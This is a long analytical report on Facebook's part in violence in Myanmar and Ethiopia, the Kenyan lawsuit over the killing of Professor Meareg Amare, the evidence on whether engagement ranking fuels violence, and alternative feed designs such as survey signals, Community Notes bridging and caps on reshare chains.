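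In November 2018, the consultancy BSR published an assessment of Facebook in Myanmar, which Facebook had commissioned. It found that people were using Facebook to spread hate and cause harm offline. Facebook agreed that it had not done enough to prevent this. BSR also stressed causes that Facebook did not control, such as weak legal protection and long-standing ethnic conflict. Its recommendations dealt mainly with governance, enforcement of Facebook's rules and work with local groups. The assessment did not measure the effect of ranking.

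Amnesty International assigned ranking a much larger role. In *The Social Atrocity* (2022), it concluded that Facebook's algorithms had actively promoted content inciting violence against the Rohingya, and that Meta had substantially contributed to the abuses. The report relied heavily on internal company documents, including a 2019 note in which staff wrote that virality, recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant part of why hateful speech flourished on the platform.

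Amnesty's most direct evidence concerns a video of Wirathu, a Buddhist monk notorious for his speeches against Muslims. According to an internal Facebook document from 2020, more than 70% of the video's views came from suggestions shown to people who had been watching something else. This is much stronger evidence than a high view count, because it shows how viewers reached the video. However, it covers only one video, three years after the expulsions, and video suggestions are only one part of Facebook's ranking.

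Facebook adopted Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) as the goal of its feed in January 2018, so MSI cannot have caused the 2017 violence in Myanmar. The earlier feed also rewarded engagement, but its weights and its effect on posts in Burmese are not public.

Amnesty International's conclusion is partly legal. Its later report on Ethiopia, *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023), explains the standard, which comes from international guidelines for responsible business. A company contributes to a harm if its activities, together with those of others, cause the harm, facilitate it or give someone an incentive to commit it, and if the contribution is more than minor. A company can meet this test even if nobody can estimate how many attacks would have happened without its contribution.

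Rohingya refugees have sought compensation in several ways. In 2021 young people in the camps in Bangladesh asked Facebook to pay for education there, and the company replied that it did not engage directly in philanthropy. Refugees then sued Meta in California for more than $150 billion, but a federal district court dismissed the suit as filed too late. In January 2025 a Rohingya activist and several organisations asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether Meta had misled investors about its role. None of this had brought the refugees any money by then.

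### Ethiopia's war and the languages Facebook could read

War broke out in Ethiopia on 4 November 2020 between the federal government and forces loyal to the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), which ran the northern region of Tigray. It lasted until a peace agreement in November 2022. The TPLF had dominated the national government for decades, and many Ethiopians resented it. During the war this resentment extended to Tigrayan civilians, whom the authorities detained in large numbers. Amnesty International cites an estimate that up to 600,000 civilians died, and it found that all sides had committed war crimes.

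Much of the hateful material on Facebook in Ethiopia came from powerful people using their own names. In July 2021 the prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, called Tigrayan forces "weeds" and a "cancer" in a post that users shared more than 8,000 times. The post was still up in October 2023. A UN-appointed commission of experts found that online hate had stoked tensions and made people targets for violence. One commissioner said that state officials and the media had actively spread this hate.

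Facebook had received many warnings about Ethiopia. In April 2020 the UN's expert on freedom of expression advised it to give its growing number of Ethiopian users more local support. That June, digital rights groups wrote to warn the company that posts on Facebook could lead to violence against minorities. They asked it to stop its algorithms from promoting incitement, consider temporary changes to sharing, and assess its effect on human rights in the country. In the same month, the murder of the Oromo singer Hachalu Hundessa set off mob violence and a surge of online calls for revenge.

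Facebook did not translate its rules into Amharic, Ethiopia's federal working language, until after that. Its staff had already written in June 2020 that there were "significant gaps" in the data they used to find harmful posts in the countries most at risk, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Internal documents from 2020 show that Facebook had no hate-speech classifier for Ethiopia. As in Myanmar, its automated removal system could not read the local typeface.

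Facebook listed Amharic and Oromo among the languages for which it would expand its automated systems in the first half of 2021, months after the war began. Another document from that year rated the risk of violence in Ethiopia as "dire" and the company's ability to deal with inciting posts there as zero out of three. New America describes a 2021 slideshow in which staff wrote that missing classifiers, poor localisation and a lack of people made most of the company's safety systems much less effective outside the United States.

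The 25 or so moderators worked in Nairobi for Sama, a contractor, and covered Amharic, Tigrinya and Oromo. Ethiopia had about 6.4 million Facebook users in 2021, or roughly 256,000 per moderator. That was more than ten times TikTok's figure in the EU in late 2023, although companies count moderators differently.

Facebook was also slow to decide what to do about new slurs. A moderator who spotted one reported it to a quality analyst at Sama, who passed it to specialists in Ireland. One moderator told Amnesty International that an answer could take months. Terms such as "daytime hyena", used against Tigrayans, had time to become common before Facebook made a decision.

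By September 2023 Meta could review posts in four of Ethiopia's roughly 85 languages: Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. These are the four most widely spoken, so critics' comparison of the two numbers exaggerates the gap, but people who wrote in the other languages had no reviewer who could be expected to understand them.

#### A rumour that reached the Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board examined an Ethiopian post from July 2021 in which a user claimed, without evidence, that Tigrayan forces had killed, raped and looted in the Amhara region with help from Tigrayan civilians. Facebook's software flagged the post, and two reviewers in turn decided to remove it. Meta restored it after the Board selected the case. The Board told Meta to remove it again, because an unverified rumour of that kind could lead to violence during a war.

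More moderators would not have prevented this mistake, because the company made it by overruling reviewers whose decision the Board endorsed. The Board also recommended an independent assessment of how people had used Facebook to spread hate and rumours in Ethiopia. Meta replied in January 2022 that it would consider whether this was feasible. Amnesty found no sign that the work had begun by October 2023.

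Amnesty dates the decision to 14 February 2021, while *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) dates it to December 2021. The December date is correct because the post described events of July 2021.

### The killing of Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare was a Tigrayan professor of chemistry at Bahir Dar University, in the Amhara region. In October 2021 a Facebook post gave his name, photograph and workplace and accused him of links to the TPLF. *Facebook Posts 'Led To My Dad's Murder'* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that posts also published his home address, and that a post the next day urged readers to "drink his blood". Other users wrote that the accusations were false. Some commenters told people to act quickly, complaining that the posts were only warning the professor.

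His son, Abrham Meareg, says he reported the posts repeatedly through Facebook's ordinary reporting tool and heard nothing. About three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed the professor home from the university and shot him outside his house. Abrham says Facebook messaged him eight days after the killing, agreeing that the posts had broken its rules.

Amnesty and Gathimba both date the killing to 3 November 2021. *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026) puts it in October, possibly through confusion with the date of the posts. The November date fits the three-week interval and matches the lawsuit. Goldberg wrongly dates the outbreak of the war to 2021, since it was a year old when the professor died.

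The killing and the content of the posts are not in serious doubt. The evidence that Facebook ignored the reports until it was too late is mainly the son's account, though the company's records could easily confirm or disprove it. He also told Goldberg that the killers had quoted what they saw on Facebook to justify themselves. If a court accepts this, it will be strong evidence that the posts influenced the killers, but it will not show how the posts reached them, and the claim that Facebook's algorithm promoted the posts is so far an allegation.

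Amnesty International concluded in *Ethiopia*, the announcement of its report, that Meta's failures "ultimately contributed" to the killing. Amnesty is not a neutral observer, because it has formally joined the resulting court case as an interested party and one of the people suing Meta has worked for Amnesty. Its conclusions about Meta therefore need more independent support than its quotations from internal documents do.

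### The case in Kenya

Abrham Meareg sued Meta in the High Court of Kenya on 14 December 2022, together with Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that defends the constitution. Tekle is an Ethiopian living in Kenya who had investigated the war's abuses for Amnesty. Facebook posts had falsely called him an agent of the TPLF, and he says he cannot safely return to Ethiopia.

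They want Meta to stop its algorithms recommending hateful posts, employ enough moderators who understand local languages and context, and pay into a fund for victims. Amnesty puts the fund at $1.6 billion. Africanews' *Court allows case of promoting Ethiopia violence against Facebook to proceed* (2025) puts the claim at $2.4 billion.

The parties first argued over whether a Kenyan court could hear the case. Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, reports that the court could find no Meta premises in Kenya where the papers could be delivered, and in April 2023 allowed the petitioners to serve the company in California.

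Meta then asked the court to throw the case out. Kenya Law's *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), the text of the ruling on that request, records its main arguments:

- Kenya's constitution does not apply abroad, and the events had happened in Ethiopia.
- Meta had no employees or infrastructure in Kenya, and its contractor there had stopped moderating in March 2023.
- The dispute was really about a contract, because every user accepts Facebook's terms of service, which send disputes to courts in California.

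Justice Lawrence Mugambi rejected the request on 3 April 2025. He held that the case concerned fundamental rights, not only a contract, and that the High Court could consider decisions made by moderators in Kenya even if the effects were in another country. Meta had concentrated moderation for much of Africa in Nairobi, which gave people outside Kenya a reason to sue it there.

Mugambi did not rule on whether Meta was responsible for anything. A Kenyan judge may strike out a case at this stage only if it is plainly hopeless, and he noted that the two sides disagreed about the facts. He found the questions important enough for a bench of at least three judges, including how far a platform should answer for human rights violations that involve its AI and whether it deliberately uses algorithms that treat some regions worse than others.

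Amnesty International reported that Meta had asked for permission to appeal. In October 2026 a director of Foxglove, a British group that supports the petitioners, told Goldberg that they expected the Court of Appeal's decision on jurisdiction "any day now". The court had already ruled against Meta on jurisdiction in September 2024, in two cases brought by former moderators in Nairobi. Those cases had a more obvious connection to Kenya because the moderators had worked there.

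Meanwhile, the petitioners asked the High Court to let them add new evidence. Gathimba reported that the court would hear Meta's objections on 12 November 2026. Nearly four years after the filing, the parties were still arguing over evidence, and the peace in Tigray had collapsed.

### Did ranking increase the violence?

Hateful posts on Facebook could have increased violence in three ways. The network gave millions of people a quick way to publish and share, governments and activists used it for propaganda, and the ranking system may have shown their posts to more people, or to different people, than a chronological feed would have. Evidence for the first two does not show that ranking increased violence.

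Suppose researchers could compare similar districts during a war. In one month, districts with few Facebook users have 10 attacks per million people, those with many users and a chronological feed have 14, and those with many users and an engagement-ranked feed have 17. Access to Facebook then accounts for four extra attacks per million people, and ranking for three. A study that compared only the first and last groups would find seven extra attacks, but could not show how many were due to access and how many to ranking.

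The best quantitative studies of social media and violence come from countries other than Myanmar and Ethiopia, and they do not isolate the effect of ranking. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Müller and Schwarz found that when hostility to refugees on Facebook rose in Germany, attacks on refugees rose more in places where people used Facebook heavily. The difference largely disappeared when local internet problems or Facebook outages cut people off. This makes it much less likely that heavy Facebook use was only a sign of places that were already more violent. But the study cannot separate the effect of ranking, because an outage also removes the posts and the ability to organise.

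*Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019) studied VK, a Russian social network. VK's first users were mostly students at the founder's university, so it spread earlier in some of their home cities for reasons unrelated to ethnic tension. The study used this difference to estimate VK's effect on ethnic hate crime. More use of VK led to more hate crime, but mainly in cities where nationalist parties had already been popular. Myanmar and Ethiopia both had strong ethnic hostility before Facebook arrived, so the finding makes an effect there more plausible. The study again measured the effect of the network as a whole, not the separate effects of ranking or moderation.

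Propaganda can also increase killing without engagement ranking. In 1994, a Rwandan radio station called for the murder of Tutsis. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, compared villages that could receive the station with villages where hills blocked the signal, and attributed about 10% of participation in the genocide to the broadcasts. An army with 12 million Facebook followers, or a prime minister, has some of the same power as a radio station.

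No comparable estimate of the effect of ranking has been published for either Myanmar or Ethiopia. The evidence for an effect is indirect. In experiments, engagement-based feeds showed Americans more anger and outrage, and Facebook staff believed that the platform's design helped hateful speech to flourish. At least some of this probably applied in Myanmar and Ethiopia, where moderation was much weaker. However, showing people more hate does not necessarily change how many of them commit violence, or when.

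Better evidence would have to come largely from Meta. If the company has kept its logs, they could show what share of a hateful post's views came from followers, from friends' shares and from recommendations. Engineers could then re-rank the same posts chronologically, or with lower weights for comments and reshares, and estimate how many people would have seen them.

Measuring the effect on violence is harder. An ordinary A/B test would not work well, because an attacker with the calmer feed may still hear a rumour from a friend with the usual one. Researchers would need to compare whole districts that got a ranking change at different times, with the timing set at random or for reasons unrelated to the violence. Facebook temporarily weakened some engagement terms in Ethiopia and Myanmar as one of its "soft actions", so the ranking there may have been milder than elsewhere during part of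 the war. But it chose those countries because they were dangerous, and if violence was already rising, a simple before-and-after comparison could make a useful measure look harmful.

Proof about one killing would require less. In the Meareg case, the petitioners' claims differ greatly in what it would take to establish them:

| Claim | Evidence so far | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
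| Facebook left the posts up despite reports | The son's account, including Facebook's late reply | Records of the reports and of any review |
| The posts influenced the killers | The son's statement that they quoted Facebook | Testimony from the killers or witnesses, or data from their phones |
| Ranking brought the posts to the killers | The petitioners' allegation | Logs of who saw the posts and why the system showed them |

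The petitioners could prove the first two without proving the third. That would support their demand for more and better moderators but leave their case against the algorithm much weaker.

Meta told Amnesty in 2023 that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the report and could not say more because of the lawsuit. It says it treats Ethiopia as a high priority and employs people with local knowledge, and that in 2021 it hired more Ethiopians and invested in better detection. It also points out that less than 10% of Ethiopians use Facebook.

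Facebook's limited reach in Ethiopia is some evidence against the claim that it drove the war. An estimated 5.3% of the population used it in 2021. The government cut off Tigray's internet and phones the day after fighting began, so posts had little chance to spread within the region, although soldiers and militia from elsewhere could have seen them before they arrived. People who didn't use Facebook could also hear its rumours from those who did. A Tigrayan woman in the capital, Addis Ababa, told Amnesty that colleagues believed whatever they read about Tigrayans on Facebook.

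Low usage is a much weaker defence in the professor's case. Tigray's internet shutdown did not cover Bahir Dar, and the posts identified one man and told people where to find him, so they could lead to his death even if they reached only a few people willing to kill him.

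## Feeds that optimise for something other than engagement

A platform that cannot find every hateful post in Burmese or Amharic can still change how its feed ranks posts. Engineers can add other terms to a post's engagement score, such as the chance that a user will say the post was worth their time, or let users choose the weights.

Changing the order of posts changes what people read, even when they don't notice the change. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's popular feed, with the same ten posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds of people choosing it by about 40%, but didn't significantly change how trustworthy or well made they thought it was.

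### Asking whether a post was worth the time

A platform can show a small random sample of users a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" and train a model on the answers. The model then predicts what each user would say about each post, in the same way that other models predict likes:

score = engagement score + *w* × predicted probability of a "yes"

Under Facebook's 2018 weights, the street-fight post from the neighbourhood group scored 2.25 and the playground post scored 0.95. If the model predicts a 60% chance of a "yes" for the playground post and 30% for the street-fight post, the playground post ranks higher once a "yes" counts for more than about 4.3 likes.

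Real predictions are much less sharp. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a one-day workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which already used such surveys. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers. For a yes-or-no question, well-calibrated predictions with that correlation would typically differ from the average by only about 10 percentage points. If the model predicts 50% for the playground and 40% for the street fight, a "yes" has to be worth more than 13 likes.

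Even weak predictions can help when a platform applies them to billions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models was associated with users staying on the platform in the long term, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

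Surveying random users also reduces the influence of the most active users, who supply most of the likes and comments. But the answers depend on the wording. Few people choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, so YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Companies can also pick a question for the answers it will produce. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

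Someone therefore still has to choose the values, by wording the question and weighting the answer. Ravi Iyer, a co-author who used to work at Meta, told Hendrix (2024) in the interview *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* that "not making a choice is still a choice". He is right that engagement weights are not neutral, since Facebook also made a judgement when it decided to count a long comment as 30 likes. That leaves open whether a company should make such judgements alone.

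Surveys can also collect too few answers in less widely used languages. If a platform collects a million answers in proportion to views, only about 1,000 will come from a language with 0.1% of views. The company could survey speakers of that language more often. There is some evidence that training models on survey answers works across languages, as Facebook's staff reported in 2019 that models trained on answers about the quality of comments "performed well" outside English.

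The survey collects answers from a post's readers but not from the person the post describes, and a larger sample would not change that. Readers who believed the posts accusing Meareg Amare, the Ethiopian professor, might have said those posts were worth their time.

### Adding a score for quality

A quality score is the same for every viewer. Platforms calculate it from the ratings of paid reviewers, from classifiers for problems such as clickbait, or from facts about the source, such as how well other websites link to it. The platform then multiplies the quality score by a weight and adds the result to each post's engagement score.

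Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases in which the early and late effects of quality ranking had opposite signs:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed many quality terms for a random group of users | After a month, they saw about 0.4% more posts | After two years, they were less active than other users |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down by 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in a comparison group |

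Launch tests usually last one or two weeks, so a team that looked only at activity would probably have made the wrong decision both times. Iyer told Hendrix that it is hard to convince someone that a change that hurts their metrics now will help in two years.

These results support the companies' argument that a better feed keeps more users, but only for some kinds of quality. At Facebook, the largest effects came from the terms for clickbait and for pages that exist mainly to show ads, both of which waste the reader's time. Hatred of a minority may not bother most readers. In the experiment that hid toxic posts, people spent less time on Facebook within weeks, and nobody has shown that their use would later have risen.

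Quality scores work best alongside predictions of engagement. Several platforms have kept groups of users on largely chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to stay. On Twitter, users on these feeds saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. Jonathan Stray, another co-author, told Hendrix that nobody had ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015.

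### Letting users set the goal

Bonsai, a system that El Malki and colleagues built for Bluesky, lets users describe the feed they want in ordinary language, such as thoughtful posts from experts on climate policy. A language model suggests sources and rules for what to include, which the user can edit. The system collects posts from those sources, and a language model scores each one against the user's description. The user also sets the weights for relevance, recency and popularity in the ranking formula.

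Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai over several weeks. They found new material and filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to, and some struggled with it. People who volunteer to design their own feed are probably more patient than most users, so the effort could be a serious obstacle on a large platform.

Few people change even simple settings. In research on Twitter in 2022, between 1% and 10% of users had turned off the algorithmic feed, which suggests that non-personalised feeds required by law will also reach few people unless they are the default. According to a Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. Most people still restored the counts, so inertia explains only part of the difference.

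An easier control is the small cross on each post that removes it from the feed. Facebook trained a model to predict whether someone would click the cross, and subtracted the prediction from each post's score. In a 2022 analysis, people surveyed after this change said 3.3% more often that posts were worth their time, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. Organised groups can abuse the control by hiding or reporting posts they want to suppress, so some platforms limit how much these signals count.

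User control does little to protect people outside the conversation. A person who enjoys attacks on a minority can ask Bonsai for more of them, and the better the system follows instructions, the more attacks it will show.

### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Bridging-based ranking favours posts approved by people who usually disagree with one another. Its best-documented use is in X's Community Notes, where volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and an algorithm selects the notes to show everyone. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) describes the main part of this algorithm.

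1. The algorithm arranges the ratings in a table, or matrix, with a row for each rater and a column for each note. Most cells are empty, because nobody rates every note.
2. It describes each rating with a simple formula:

   predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the general average, *i*ᵤ is the rater's generosity and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness. *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints.
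3. It finds the values that best fit the known ratings, with a penalty for large values. This step is called matrix factorisation. The scale emerges from who tends to agree with whom, so nobody labels the raters as left or right.
4. X publishes a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

If raters like a note because they share its viewpoint, the product *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ accounts for their approval. The helpfulness score measures the remaining approval. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note that scores −0.08 or lower counts as unhelpful. Notes that score between this and the threshold for helpful need more ratings.

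Suppose 80 raters are at −1 on the scale (the left) and 20 are at +1 (the right), the general average is 0.2 and all raters are equally generous. Ignoring the penalty for now, the formula gives these results for two invented notes:

| Note | Average rating, left | Average rating, right | Overall average | Helpfulness | Viewpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | Published |
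| Partisan | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 | Not published |

The partisan note has the higher average because most raters are on the left, but only the neutral note passes. A large group cannot get a note published just by outvoting a small one.

#### Few notes, published late

The penalty makes the system cautious. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness, so that

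published score = average helpfulness × *k* / (*k* + 8.97)

where *k* is the number of real ratings. If the left and right supply equal numbers of ratings, the neutral note scores 0.35 after 20 ratings and needs 36 to reach 0.40. A note with an average helpfulness of 0.42 needs 180. This protects against a few lucky or coordinated ratings, but it also makes good notes wait.

X publishes about 9% of Community Notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every test except the one for helpfulness, and found that a third would pass that too if they received enough further ratings of the same kind. Many will never pass, because 44% of the older notes in this group got no more ratings from established raters after their first day.

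Studies cited by Laprevotte found that published notes cut later resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%. But notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened. If reshares follow the same pattern, a typical note prevents only about a tenth of them. The delay matters most in a crisis. The British think tank Demos found that notes failed to limit the false information behind the riots of summer 2024, according to VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*.

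X has tried to publish notes faster. Since July 2025 it has let outside developers' AI systems write notes, and later that year it added a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. People still rate the notes, so writing them faster does not remove the wait for ratings. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published 35,945 that X's system did not, and their quality was similar to that of the notes only X's system published. The rule also missed about a quarter of the notes that X did publish, and it published the notes both systems chose a median of only 0.9 hours earlier.

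Meta ended fact-checking in the United States in 2025 and has since used a version of X's algorithm there to choose which proposed notes to publish. It publishes only 6% of them.

#### Languages with too few volunteers

Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, sorted 671,358 notes on X from September 2024 to June 2025 by language. Of these, 413,950 were in English, and X published 7.8% of them. It published a higher share in some other languages, including Turkish (16.5%), perhaps partly because it uses different models to make publication easier where there are fewer raters. In Polish, it published only 5.8%.

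The system hardly worked in the languages with the fewest notes. In 42 of the 48 languages in which people wrote fewer than 100 notes, X published none. Somali, one of the four Ethiopian languages in which Meta could review posts by 2023, had only one note in ten months. People wrote fewer than 700 notes in Indian languages, even though India is among the most active countries on X. However, X had opened the programme there only in April 2024. The exact counts are uncertain because software identified the languages and was least reliable for the rarest ones. The study also couldn't compare these counts with the number of misleading posts in each language.

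Notes also depend on the professional fact-checkers they are supposed to replace. Only 3.2% of notes cited one, but X published 12.7% of those, compared with 8.1% of the rest. Many fact-checking organisations rely on Meta for funding. If Meta replaced them with notes worldwide, volunteers in some languages would lose the only local organisation they could cite.

#### When the majority agrees and is wrong

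Bridging can hide a true complaint by a persecuted minority. Suppose the viewpoint scale matches an ethnic divide, and someone writes a note correcting a false rumour about the minority. Minority raters give it 1 and majority raters give it 0. Its helpfulness is 0.3, the same as the partisan note's, so X would not publish it. The formula measures agreement, so it cannot distinguish a biased note from an accurate one that the majority resents.

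The opposite error can occur when the scale follows a different divide. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X's system uses only one dimension, to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data, though the company expects to add more as the data grow. Suppose that dimension separates government supporters from the opposition, with 45 raters from the ethnic majority and 5 from the minority on each side. A note repeats a prejudice common to both sides. Majority raters give it 0.9 and minority raters give it 0, so each side's average is 0.81. The algorithm estimates that the note has a neutral viewpoint and a helpfulness of 0.61, and publishes it. All ten minority raters objected, but the algorithm's single dimension does not distinguish them from the majority raters.

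The Oversight Board warned of this danger in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026). It advised Meta not to introduce notes in countries in crisis or prolonged conflict, and to be extremely cautious where a single scale cannot describe the divisions behind political violence. By that standard, Ethiopia and Myanmar would be among the last places to use the system. Meta agreed to implement the recommendation in part. In *Community Notes PAO* (2026), it said it would take time to consider the Board's criteria before expanding abroad, and would still remove misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm.

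### Testing new rankings on real feeds

Researchers have tested related ideas on whole feeds with browser extensions that reorder posts before people see them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this on X in the summer of 2024, and *Science* published a version in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. The extension moved posts that had at least four of these features. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants normally saw.

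The experiment lasted ten days, and feeds were changed only in the last seven. It was completed by 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans. In one part, the extension moved the hostile posts far down the feeds of a random group, which cut that group's exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it added such posts and raised exposure by 23%. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with people whose feeds had not changed, those who saw less hostility were 2.1 degrees warmer, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder.

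The warming effect plausibly lies between about 0.2 and 4.1 degrees, so it could be very small. But the two parts of the experiment moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, which makes a chance result less likely. People who saw less hostility also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, though not in the survey afterwards. Time spent, likes and reposts did not change significantly, but the experiment was too small to rule out modest losses of engagement.

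Choosing the features again requires someone to decide what is harmful. A post by a member of a persecuted group might express anger at the ruling party, distrust of its supporters, a wish to avoid them and a refusal to compromise with the party. The post could then count as having four of the eight features, even if every complaint in it were true.

#### Five rankings over six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was a competition to design feeds that improve relations between groups. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the entries and two rankings by the researchers on 9,386 Americans between September 2024 and February 2025. A browser extension applied the rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, while a control group kept the normal feeds. In the table, polarisation means how much people prefer their own party to the other.

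| Ranking | What it did | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Sorted posts and comments by signs of compassion, curiosity, reasoning and similar qualities | No significant change in polarisation |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also subtracted points for traits such as insults and moral outrage | Polarisation down 0.042 standard deviations |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | Polarisation down 0.044; worse reported experiences |
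| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that contradict party stereotypes | No significant change in polarisation; worse reported experiences |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | No significant change in polarisation; less time on X |

The ranking that also demoted toxic posts used the formula

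score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

with no term for engagement. Engagement still mattered, because the platform's own algorithm had already chosen the few dozen posts that the extension sorted. Diverse Approval had a language model score each post from 1 to 5 for an average Republican and an average Democrat, and used the lower of the two scores. A post with scores of 5 and 2 therefore ranked below one with 3 and 3, and did not qualify at all, since the minimum was 3 from both.

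Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. That would reverse about two and a half years of the average rise in the United States. Part of the change came from people liking their own party less. The rankings had no significant effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party or support for political violence.

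Stray and colleagues planned to measure ten main outcomes. If the rankings had no effect on any of them and the outcomes were independent, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one result as strong as the one for polarisation. The polarisation result is therefore suggestive on its own, but its direction matches the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, and all five rankings moved polarisation the same way. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though those who dropped out did not differ noticeably between groups.

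The effect on engagement was small. People spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. X's own feed was therefore not maximising the time people spent, and a company in that position could reduce hostility without losing attention. Users reported a slightly worse experience overall, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both inserted posts from accounts that people did not follow, and news can be depressing. A feed that improves relations between parties may therefore be less pleasant to use.

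The extension worked only on desktop computers and could not change what politicians and publishers posted, so a platform-wide rollout might have a larger effect. It might also lead publishers to write whatever the classifiers reward. Before launch, the team found a weakness of this kind in its classifier for nuance, which mostly measured comment length, and dropped that classifier.

The team could spot that error because it could read the posts. It did not systematically validate the language model it used to judge what Republicans and Democrats would value, even though the test was in the United States. A platform that used such a model for Tigrinya or Quechua would be relying on it to interpret languages in which earlier models have performed poorly, and social divisions that its designers may not know. Survey answers, dislikes and agreement between opposing groups can be used without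 software that interprets the text, but only if enough people who speak the language use the platform, answer its questions and feel safe giving an honest opinion.

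## Limits on spread and moderation built with local speakers

A platform can slow rumours without knowing what they say if it makes posts harder to share once they have been reshared many times. This works as easily in Tigrinya as in English. Facebook staff called such measures "content-agnostic" and wanted them for the countries most at risk, where the company lacked fact-checkers and classifiers. They also thought these measures were easier to defend, because nobody has to judge individual posts. But limits on spread apply to flood warnings as well as lies, so a platform still needs people who can read the posts.

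### Capping reshare chains

*The Case To Reform The Share Button, According To Facebook's Own Research* (Kantrowitz, 2021) first reported leaked Facebook research that linked misinformation to long chains of reshares. People who saw a reshare of a reshare were four times as likely to be seeing misinformation as people who saw a typical photo or link (Social Media Today). In India, people who saw posts from deep in a chain were 20 times as likely. About 38% of views of false links and 65% of views of false photos came after two reshares, compared with about 20% of views of posts from Pages, the public profiles of organisations and celebrities (Social Media Today).

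Suppose a platform removes the share button once a post is two reshares away from the original. In this invented example, every reshared copy gets 100 views. The family news and the Page's report draw less interest at each step. Each copy of the rumour leads to two more until people lose interest after the fifth step.

| Post | Views of the original | First reshares | Second reshares | Later reshares | Total without a cap | Views lost to the cap |
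|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family news | 100 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 200 | 13% |
| Rumour | 100 | 200 | 400 | 5,600 | 6,300 | 89% |
| Report from a large Page | 100,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 110,000 | 2% |

The cap barely affects a national newspaper, but it would have done just as little to restrict the Myanmar army's celebrity pages or an Ethiopian prime minister. If news of a march spreads from friend to friend, the cap would restrict the neighbourhood group organising it as much as it restricts the rumour.

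Facebook has generally demoted posts from long reshare chains instead of removing the share button. This can work nearly as well, because the effect compounds with each reshare. If the platform halves the views of every copy from the second reshare onwards, each copy of the rumour leads to only one more, and the total falls from 6,300 views to 1,100.

In practice, the effects have been smaller but still large. McNeil and Milko, who reviewed leaked documents for the Associated Press, describe a tool that favoured posts shared by a user's direct contacts. According to an internal report from 2020, the tool cut the prevalence of viral inflammatory posts by 25% and of photo misinformation by 48.5%.

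According to Amnesty International, an employee who tested a limit on reshare depth in 2019 found that it reduced several harms, including calls to violence. Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) fell, but other core engagement measures did not change. MSI counted reshares, so a limit on resharing was almost bound to lower it. The employee recommended the limit for emergencies and suggested that a weak form could be permanent.

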